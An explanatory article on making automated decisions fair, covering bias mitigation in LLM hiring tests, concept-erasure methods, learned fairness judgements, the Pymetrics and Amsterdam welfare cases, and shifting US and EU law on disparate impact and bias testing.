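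An instruction can also narrow the gap between groups while making individual decisions worse. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared models' answers when the prompt stated a person's race and gender with their answers when it left those details out. The answers were measured in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of "yes" and 1 means 73%.

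| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance from blind answer | GPT-4.1: average distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups but moved answers further from the blind ones. For example, suppose the blind answer is 0, and naming the person's sex changes it to 1 for women and −1 for men. An instruction that moves both answers to 5 closes the gap but makes the model far too likely to say yes.

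Christian and Mazor let the model send the question to a fresh copy of itself without details such as race and gender, so that the copy could not use them. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used this option in only 24% of cases, and about a third of its requests still contained a gendered pronoun. An employer could remove the details automatically instead, but this is fairness through unawareness, and proxies remain. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with college affiliations, the open models favoured alumni of two historically Black colleges over alumni of two mostly White universities by 2.3 to 7.6 points. Race may not explain the whole gap, because a candidate's college is also related to other characteristics.

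An employer also cannot assume that the bias always runs in the same direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. The estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the men's versions, which also used words such as "decisive" where the women's used words such as "empathetic". When the wording was identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a job advertisement led models to favour non-White candidates, while coded language about cultural fit had the opposite effect. A fixed bonus for one group would therefore correct some decisions and distort others.

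### Erasing a direction

The second approach grew out of work on word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from text so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. Early methods tried to make words such as "nurse" neutral by removing their lean towards "he" or "she". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two of these methods and found that they mostly hid the bias. Words that had leaned towards the same gender still clustered together, so a word's original lean could be inferred from its neighbours. For example, "nurse" could be equally far from "he" and "she" but still close to "receptionist".

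*Null It Out* (2020) proposed a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the vectors. Its weights form a vector w, which points in some direction.
2. Remove the part of every vector x that lies in that direction, leaving x − (w·x / w·w)w. Geometrically, this flattens the cloud of points onto a surface at right angles to w, like a shadow on a wall.
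3. Train a new classifier on the flattened vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

Removing one direction is often not enough. Suppose each person's vector has two numbers. Women average (1, 1) and men (−1, −1), and within each group the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 15. The best classifier gives the numbers weights of 15 and 1, because the first is less noisy. Removing the direction defined by those weights leaves the women's average at about (−0.06, 0.93) and the men's at the opposite point, so a second classifier can still separate the two groups. But removing a second direction leaves nothing of the original vectors.

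Removing the line that joins the two averages is less destructive and makes them equal in a single step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP's 35 projections did in earlier experiments, and disturbed the relations between words less. But INLP did better on a standard test of word associations.

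*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the edit that changes the vectors least while making the averages equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ records how the numbers vary together. Reading from the right, the formula rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, picks out the direction linked to the attribute (P), reverses the scaling, and subtracts the result. In the example, this subtracts (15 × first number + second number)/16 from both of a person's numbers, which moves them parallel to the line between the averages. Someone at (1, 9) moves to (−0.5, 7.5), while the simple projection would move them to (−4, 4). The average squared change is 3.9 with LEACE and 10 with the simple projection.

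Once the averages are equal, no linear classifier trained in the ordinary way can predict the attribute better than guessing. However, as with the covariance surrogate, groups with equal averages can still have different approval rates, and a non-linear model may be able to identify the groups.

Erasure also involves the earlier choice between definitions of fairness. Suppose one number in the bank's vectors is 1 for applicants who would repay and 0 for the others, and averages 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B. A version of LEACE that knows each person's group subtracts 0.15 from everyone in A and adds 0.15 to everyone in B. The averages now match, but applicants who would repay have 0.85 in A and 1.15 in B. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasing an attribute overall from erasing it among people with the same outcome.

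### Editing a model while it decides

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector and transforms it in dozens of layers, most of which are non-linear. If an edit changed only one layer, later layers might recover the attribute. Karvonen and Marks therefore edited every layer:

1. They ran the model on invented decisions about people of different races and sexes, unrelated to the CVs, and averaged its vectors for each group.
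2. They took the difference between two groups' averages, such as Black and White, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u.
3. They calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model read a CV, they replaced every vector v with v − (v·u − b)u, for race and for sex.

If vectors for White names average 6 along the race direction and those for Black names average 2, the midpoint is 4. A vector at 5.5 moves to 4 and stays the same in all perpendicular directions. The simpler method of setting the position along the race direction to zero stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

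The table shows interview rates with the Meta prompt, averaged over the four warnings. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, included to detect any loss of ability.

| Model | White, before edit | Black, before edit | White, after edit | Black, after edit | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.5 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.1 points |
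| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.7 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.1 points |

The edit cut the average racial gap to less than one point in every model, and Mistral's gender gap from 6.8 points to 2.4. The researchers had built the edit from a different kind of clue, but it also worked on the college affiliations, leaving no average gap above about two points. This is the strongest evidence that the edit removed something more general than a reaction to certain names.

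Some failures don't show up in the averages. With one of the warnings, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit, up from 3.6 before. The edit also changed the overall interview rate of some models. Mistral's racial gap closed almost entirely because it interviewed fewer Black candidates, while Gemma-3 12B interviewed both races at a higher rate than it had interviewed either before. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a gap between 48% and 59% does not explain a rate of 67%. An employer would have to check the overall interview rate as well as the gap.

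The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, though those models' developers could. It also suits hiring better than general use. A chatbot that always neutralised information about sex might serve patients badly when their treatment depends on their sex, and its MMLU score would not necessarily reveal the problem.

### How well do internal edits hold up?

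Other internal edits have had mixed results. Many of them use steering, which adds a fixed vector to push the model towards some behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that steering often generalises poorly to reworded prompts. By that standard, Karvonen and Marks's success across several prompts is unusual. Wu and colleagues steered models to reduce their bias against African American English and found no measurable loss in general knowledge or mathematics, although their tests could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 3.5 to 4 points.

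Editing one bias can increase another. In one experiment in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), removing selected internal features cut gender bias by 9.7% and race bias by 9.4%, but raised bias about education by 75.5%. An edit can also make a model treat groups equally by extending an insult to everyone. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a steered model that was supposed to counter the statement "Boys are careless" but replied that "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility".

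More thorough erasure does more damage to related information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested methods that switch the gender represented inside Llama-2-7B, an older open model. Classifiers could identify the original gender 78.1% of the time beforehand and 63.3% after the paper's own non-linear method, but 89% to 99% after the alternatives. The non-linear method also lowered accuracy in identifying a person's profession by 6.7 points. Gender and profession are related in the text that models learn from, so it is hard to remove all trace of one without damaging the other.

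A model can also make equal decisions while representing race internally. In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applications with typically White names and 27.1% of those with typically Black names. The researchers then measured the average difference between the model's internal vectors for the two groups, and added multiples of it to the vectors for 32 approved applications with White names. Adding large multiples in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. The reverse edit rarely turned refusals for applicants with Black names into approvals.

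At the highest strength, the added difference was 40 times as large as the difference that names alone produce. The experiment therefore shows that information about race can change the model's decisions, not that it normally does. But it gives a reason to retest a model after any change to its prompt or training, because the model may still contain that information even when its approval rates are equal.

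### Learning what people consider fair

Both an instruction and an edit start from a rule that someone has already chosen. The third approach uses examples instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

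If the first answer scores one point higher, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Nobody has to define fairness, because people comparing answers can consider context that a formula for fairness would leave out.

Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of the human judgements with written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and the developer trains the reward model on these choices instead of people's.

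Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on explanations than on separate rules. It says Claude should be even-handed on contested political and moral questions, like a judge or civil servant, giving balanced information in neutral language. It also says Claude should not help businesses discriminate illegally against users. Being even-handed between opinions is different from treating groups of job applicants equally. The constitution sets no numerical limit on a gap in interview rates, so the model has to determine what fairness requires in each case.

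Some AI safety researchers expected fairness to need this kind of learning. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch described fairness as a "governance demand", something that society will press AI companies to provide. He argued that technical research helps by showing that the demand can be met, which makes it harder for companies to dismiss it as impossible. In the comments, William_S guessed that people's exact preferences about fairness have no simple mathematical formula and that machines will have to learn them. Rohin Shah suggested doing this by deciding which behaviours count as fair, training the system to produce them, and then using robustness research to make sure it stays fair in new situations.

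The hiring tests show how hard the last step is. Developers had already trained these models on human judgements, and the models seemed fair on plain CVs, but adding a paragraph about company culture brought out a bias. The training may have caused some of that bias, since the earlier comparison of 29 models found that preferences for female and Black candidates grew stronger after the second stage of training. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention overcorrection as a possible explanation for the preference for women, though their experiment cannot test it.

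Learned judgements are most useful where no formula applies, such as in a reference letter or a bedtime story. But nobody can read the learned standard and check whether the model meets it. An auditor can test the model's decisions only against a rule that someone states. Karvonen and Marks could detect the bias because they had such a rule, that a name should not change the answer. It is therefore sensible to keep an explicit test for decisions like hiring, even if the model learned its behaviour from examples.

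### Whose judgements does the model learn?

Training a language model on people's comparisons of answers can make it express only the majority's view. Suppose that 70% of the people who compare answers think a lender should ignore the history of discrimination against group B, and 30% think the lender should take it into account. The reward model scores the majority's answer ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points higher. A language model trained only to maximise the score will then give that answer every time. A formula could impose the same view, but people who disagreed could read the formula and see which view it imposed.

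Written principles make part of the choice public, but the company still chooses who writes them and decides how to use them in training. Two commenters on Critch's article raised related concerns about AI governance. Daniel Filan argued that a regulation represents particular institutions rather than humanity as a whole, and that some demands for accountability are unjust. Vanessa Kosoy warned that a powerful AI system could amplify any flaw in how its designers combined people's preferences. By the same reasoning, including more people in the comparisons would help only if the method of combining their answers were fair.

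Critch objected to letting future AI systems settle questions of social choice, because people would become less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable. Constitutional AI has the same problem, since one model judges another's answers. If both models have the same bias, their agreement is no evidence of fairness. People outside the company would need to compare a sample of the judgements with their own. They would also need to see separate results for each group of reviewers, because an average would hide disagreements between groups.

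## What happened when fairness rules were built into systems in use?

Two organisations built a fairness rule into a model used to assess real applicants, and outsiders later obtained the results. Pymetrics, an American company, screened job applicants for large employers. The city of Amsterdam wanted a model to select welfare applications for investigation. In benchmarks and simulations, by contrast, researchers choose the data and the results don't affect anyone's job or benefits.

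### A hiring model that had to pass a test

People who apply for jobs at a Pymetrics client play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, Pymetrics has at least 50 of the client's current employees play the same games, then trains the model to distinguish those employees from other players in its database. Applicants who play like the employees get high scores.

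The company took its fairness rule from American employment guidelines. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and under the "four-fifths rule", also called the 80% rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If a test passes 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Pymetrics required every model to reach 0.8 for both sexes and five racial and ethnic groups, using this procedure:

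1. The company assembles a "bias group", typically of more than 10,000 past players who have stated their race and sex, with the groups equally represented.
2. A data scientist trains a model on the game results, without race or sex.
3. The computer runs the model on the bias group and calculates the impact ratios, using cut-offs that pass the top half and the top 30% of scores.
4. If the model fails, the search moves on to other combinations of game results, looking for the most accurate model that passes. If none passes, the company releases none.

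The procedure uses protected attributes only for testing, so it works even if an employer won't reveal the race of its staff.

Researchers from Northeastern University audited this procedure in summer 2020. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report that the code did what Pymetrics said it did. Pymetrics paid for the audit through an up-front grant to the university, and four of its employees are co-authors of the paper, but the auditors kept control of the methods and results. The auditors read the code for seven finished models, one of them heavily customised for a client, but had the full data for only one. They tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the data about an employer's staff. Each time, the code either found a model that passed or stopped. A data scientist could still have released an untested model by hand. To prevent this,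 the company used a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

The audit had a narrow scope. By agreement, the auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predict performance at work. They worried that the bias group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. They considered this acceptable because Pymetrics said it re-tested its models every year on real applicants, but they did not audit those re-tests.

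### The same rule, one job at a time

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines how Pymetrics models assessed real applicants. The company provided data on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022, and could not veto the findings. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

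American guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position and counted it as having "adverse impact" if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to be a likely accident. They measured the second condition with

z = (difference in selection rates) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the selection rate of the two groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The gap counts as statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in size. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so the researchers also applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

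After this correction, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data to test (10.6%) had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 17.6% without it. These 82 positions drew 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had adverse impact, and these drew 14.7% of their applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these jobs at the same rate as each job's most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

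Pooling can hide such gaps because groups apply to different jobs. Here is an invented example with two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 200 of 300 (67%) | 205 of 300 (68%) | 1.00 |

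Neither job favours Black applicants, but more of them apply for the job that accepts most applicants, which raises their overall acceptance rate. The Berkeley admissions figures showed the opposite pattern, with an overall gap that mostly disappeared within departments. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a second way that pooling results can mislead, which happens when a model favours a group for some jobs and disfavours it for others, and the two effects cancel out in the total.

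New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but its official example appears to merge data from several employers, and an audit done that way could miss the problem.

The data do not show that any employer broke the law. They contain nothing about applicants' qualifications, how well the people hired did their jobs, or whom employers interviewed after seeing the recommendations. They come from one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads CVs. About 62% of applicants did not identify as members of any of the four racial groups in the main analysis. The researchers expect this to make their totals too low, since many positions had too few answers to test. The 10.6% share could be too high or too low, because the untested positions may differ from the tested ones.

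The researchers also examined the combinations of race and sex that the audit had left out. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions where the model had an adverse impact on Black women relative to whichever combination of race and sex it selected most.

Even with equal selection rates, one vendor's models may reject the same person everywhere, a problem the study also describes. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. The paper's headline result, that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten, is less certain because only 522 people applied to that many. Some repeated rejections may be deserved, since a person unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones. The researchers compared their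 data with an earlier experiment in which rejections by different employers looked independent. But that experiment used fictional CVs designed to be equally appealing, so it could not show how often real differences between applicants lead to repeated rejection.

### Why did the rule not carry over?

The study does not identify why models built to pass the four-fifths rule failed it in use. One likely reason is the makeup of the bias group, which consisted of past applicants to other jobs, in many countries, who had chosen to state their race and sex. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a model passes such a test only on a particular set of people. Suppose a model recommends everyone who plays cautiously. In the bias group, 60% of White players and 54% of Black players do so, a ratio of 0.90. If 60%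 of the White applicants for a certain job play cautiously but only 45% of the Black applicants do, the same model fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75. In the Pymetrics data, 42 models also served more than one employer, so a model built for one company's applicants could be used to screen another's.

Different cut-offs may also have contributed, because a model can pass at one cut-off and fail at another. The company tested its models at the top half and top 30% of scores in the bias group. On the company's advice, the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation, though some clients used other bands.

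Searching for a model that passes a fairness test can produce misleading results. Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall called this "d-hacking", short for discrimination-hacking, in a 2024 paper of that name. The term is modelled on "p-hacking", in which a scientist runs many analyses and reports the one that looks significant. Even without intending to deceive, a developer who tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap may have found a fair model or one whose gap on the test data is small only by chance.

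Suppose every candidate model would really select 60% of one group and 45% of another, a ratio of 0.75, so all of them should fail. If the developer tests a model on 200 people from each group, it has about a 25% chance of scoring 0.8 or more by luck. With ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. With 2,000 people per group, roughly the size of the racial groups in Pymetrics' test data, one model has about a 2% chance and ten have about a 17% chance. The figures for ten models assume that their results are independent. Models tested on the same people tend to pass or fail together, so the real chances would be lower. A developer can avoid the problem by testing the final model once, on people whose data wasn't used to choose it, as the Seldonian algorithms do.

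There is no direct evidence that d-hacking explains the Pymetrics results, and the company's large bias group would have limited any effect. Raghavan and Kim note that a company can add well-qualified members of a disadvantaged group to its test data, which raises the group's measured selection rate without changing anything for real applicants. For a dishonest developer, this is easier than d-hacking.

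The yearly re-tests should have caught some of these failures, and Pymetrics said it would replace any model that failed on real applicants. But a failing model can stay in use for months between tests, and the tests cannot detect a racial gap for a job where few applicants state their race.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested a model on live welfare cases and published what went wrong. The city investigates some welfare applications for errors or fraud. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in more than half the cases they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of real problems and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did.

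Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs, rather than a deep network. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcode. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on a year of more recent applications, which experts re-examined without consequences for the applicants.

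The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code, and the city ran further tests for the newsroom. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
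| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city chose the second measure, which it called the "false positive share", because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

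This choice means a model can satisfy the city's definition even if its false positive rates differ between groups. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. In the data behind the table, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would have satisfied the city's definition, but an applicant who needed no investigation would still have faced a 26% chance of being flagged if Dutch and 35% if not.

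Under the city's definition, the original model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city reweighed the training data to break the link between Western nationality and the label, which removed most of the gap between nationalities. But full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other people, and the reweighing widened that gap, which the city was not checking.

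Lighthouse Reports also found that reweighing increased the difference between groups in how often a flag was mistaken, and describes such a result as mathematically guaranteed. This overstates the impossibility theorems, which do not show that improving one measure always worsens another. A more accurate model can improve several measures at once.

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on real applications for about three months. The bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, and Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, lists it as out of use.

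The cause of the reversal is uncertain. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The weights therefore balanced the groups in a population very different from the one the model was used on. That mismatch can explain why the model flagged too many people, which a higher threshold would have fixed, but not why the errors moved from one group to another.

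Chance may also have played a part. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of women and 11.5% of men, the 2.5-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing.

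The city had also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Like the pilot model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. When the city dropped the model, it went back to its previous process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city was choosing to return to a method with biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff.

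This is a fair objection to stopping because of bias alone. But the model had also failed to reduce investigations, one of its main purposes, and the project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to abandon the plan, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, had warned that reweighing by nationality would not protect other groups, such as migrant women, and the results for parents supported his general point. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

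### Equal approvals that lower credit scores

A system can also satisfy a fairness rule exactly and still hurt the group the rule is meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled a bank whose loans change people's credit scores in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their simulations, a borrower who repaid gained 75 points and one who defaulted lost 150, so a loan raised a person's expected score only if their chance of repaying was above two-thirds.

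Suppose a default costs our bank three times what it earns on a repaid loan, so it profits only from people with more than a 75% chance of repaying. In group A, 220 of the 500 applicants have a 95% chance. In group B, 20 have a 90% chance, 200 have a 60% chance, and the other 280 are very unlikely to repay. Without a fairness rule, the bank approves 220 people in A and 20 in B.

The bank could satisfy demographic parity by refusing 200 of the good borrowers in A or by also approving the 200 borderline applicants in B. It approves the applicants in B because it would lose less on each of them than it earns on each good borrower in A. Of these new borrowers, 120 repay and gain 75 credit score points each, while 80 default and lose 150 each, a net loss of 3,000 points. The average credit score across all 500 people in group B rises by 2.1 points without the rule and falls by 3.9 points with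 it.

Liu and colleagues showed that equal opportunity, which equalises true positive rates, can cause the same kind of harm, though both rules help in other populations. A bank that only maximises profit cannot lower a group's average score if its cut-off is stricter than the point at which borrowers start to lose, as it is in this example (75% against 67%). But it may lend less than would be best for the group. Whether a rule helps therefore depends on how many people in each group are near the cut-off and how a default affects them, and a bank would have to estimate both.

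The model covers only one round of lending and measures welfare by credit scores, which leaves out what borrowers do with the money. Someone who used a loan to keep a business open might be better off despite a lower score. The model shows that harm is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

### The four-fifths rule is not the legal test

In 1978, four federal agencies published the four-fifths rule in their guidelines on employee selection, as a rough way to decide which employers to investigate. Raghavan and Kim show that American courts have generally refused to treat it as the test for discrimination. A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient even to start a case.

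One defect of the ratio as a measure is that it ignores the number of people involved. If a firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but one different decision for each sex would reverse it. At the same hiring rates, z is 1.63 with 100 men and 100 women, which is still below the usual standard for significance, and 5.2 with 1,000 of each.

The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. An employer that hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, although the two rates differ by only half a percentage point. Hiring 90% and 73% gives a ratio of 0.81, which passes despite a gap of 17 points.

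Like demographic parity, the rule also ignores who would do the job well, which is the main strength and weakness of both. Raghavan and Kim would keep comparing selection rates after a model is in use, when nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. Before release, developers have outcomes for the people in their data, so they should also check whether scores are calibrated and equally accurate for each group.

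### When using the protected attribute is unlawful

Some fairness methods use the protected attribute to make decisions (disparate treatment) in order to reduce the harm a neutral rule does to a group (disparate impact). Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, has banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which rules out separate thresholds for each group in hiring.

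The law is less clear on whether a developer may use race during training if the finished model never receives it. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because few Black candidates would have qualified. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of those who had done well, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. One reason to treat a developer differently is that rejecting a draft model before anyone has applied takes nothing away from a particular person. Raghavan and Kim report that scholars disagree about race-aware methods, and that developers are worried enough to avoid using an applicant's group as an input. Methods that use it only in training had not been widely adopted either.

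Pymetrics' approach is more cautious, because it uses race and sex only to test models and choose between them. Employers who go further can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied in good faith on federal affirmative action guidelines from 1979. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, withdrew those guidelines from July 2026.

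### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an order against disparate-impact liability. The order told federal agencies not to enforce laws against practices whose discriminatory effects are often unintended, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The transportation department dropped its own disparate-impact rule in June 2026.

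That month, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the agency's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional, including the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. It argued that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, under the Justice Department's approach the law would presume that an employer's tests are related to the job, and employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. An employer using a hiring model with a ratio of 0.6 could then avoid liability if it had any plausible reason for using the model.

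The four-fifths rule has lost part of its official standing. NT Lakis, a law firm, reports that on 31 July 2026 the federal government removed references to the guidelines that contain the rule from its own hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for private employers to the White House for review. In its agenda, the commission projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that the commission had not yet issued one.

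Disparate impact is still part of Title VII. Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and an order or a government legal opinion cannot remove it. Rejected applicants can still sue, and private cases produced most of the existing case law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the provisions as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. She argues that the law sets the right test for any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. That test would matter for Pymetrics too, since neither the audit nor the later study checked whether its games predict good work.

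A company that builds hiring models therefore risks a disparate impact suit from applicants if it ignores a large gap, and a disparate treatment suit from other applicants if it closes the gap by using race. The federal government is more likely to support the disparate treatment suit.

### Testing for bias without knowing who is in which group

All these tests require data on who belongs to which group, which organisations often lack. In the Pymetrics data, only 40% of applicants had stated their race, partly because employers could stop the company from asking. In 2020, Pymetrics had told its auditors that more than 75% of players completed its survey.

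Organisations sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, but errors in the estimates can make a gap look smaller. The bank's original model approved 60% of group A and 25% of group B. Suppose the bank guesses each applicant's group and is right 80% of the time in both groups, whether or not the applicant gets a loan. The approval rate is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% = 53% for the people it assigns to A and 32% for those it assigns to B. The measured gap is 21 points instead of 35, and the impact ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.60. The bank can correct for this if it knows how often its guesses are wrong, but the correction fails if the errors are related to the decisions, for example if the members of B with the most typical surnames are also the most likely to be refused.

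Official data are becoming scarcer in the United States. Since 1966, large employers have had to report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC, which used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December 2026 to end this requirement. Because the reports covered employees, not applicants, regulators could not have used them to detect a biased screening model directly, but could have used them to decide where to look for one.

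European data protection rules restrict the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, religion and health, which makes it hard to check for bias against the people those rules protect. The rules also prevented Amsterdam from giving individual records to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned only totals. This worked fairly well, although the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

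The EU AI Act of 2024 creates an exception. Under Article 10(5), companies that supply "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for selecting job applicants, may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The main conditions are:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The company limits who can use the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and does not pass them to anyone else.
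- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- It records why it needed them.

The exception lets companies use such data but does not require applicants to provide it, so a European version of Pymetrics could still have too few answers to test for bias in many of its jobs. The duty to delete the data may also make it harder to re-test a model later, when the applicants have changed. Sex and age are not specially protected data, so companies can test for sex and age bias under the ordinary privacy rules.

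The Act's main duties for such systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to delay them until as late as December 2027 and to let companies use sensitive data for bias checks on other AI systems as well.
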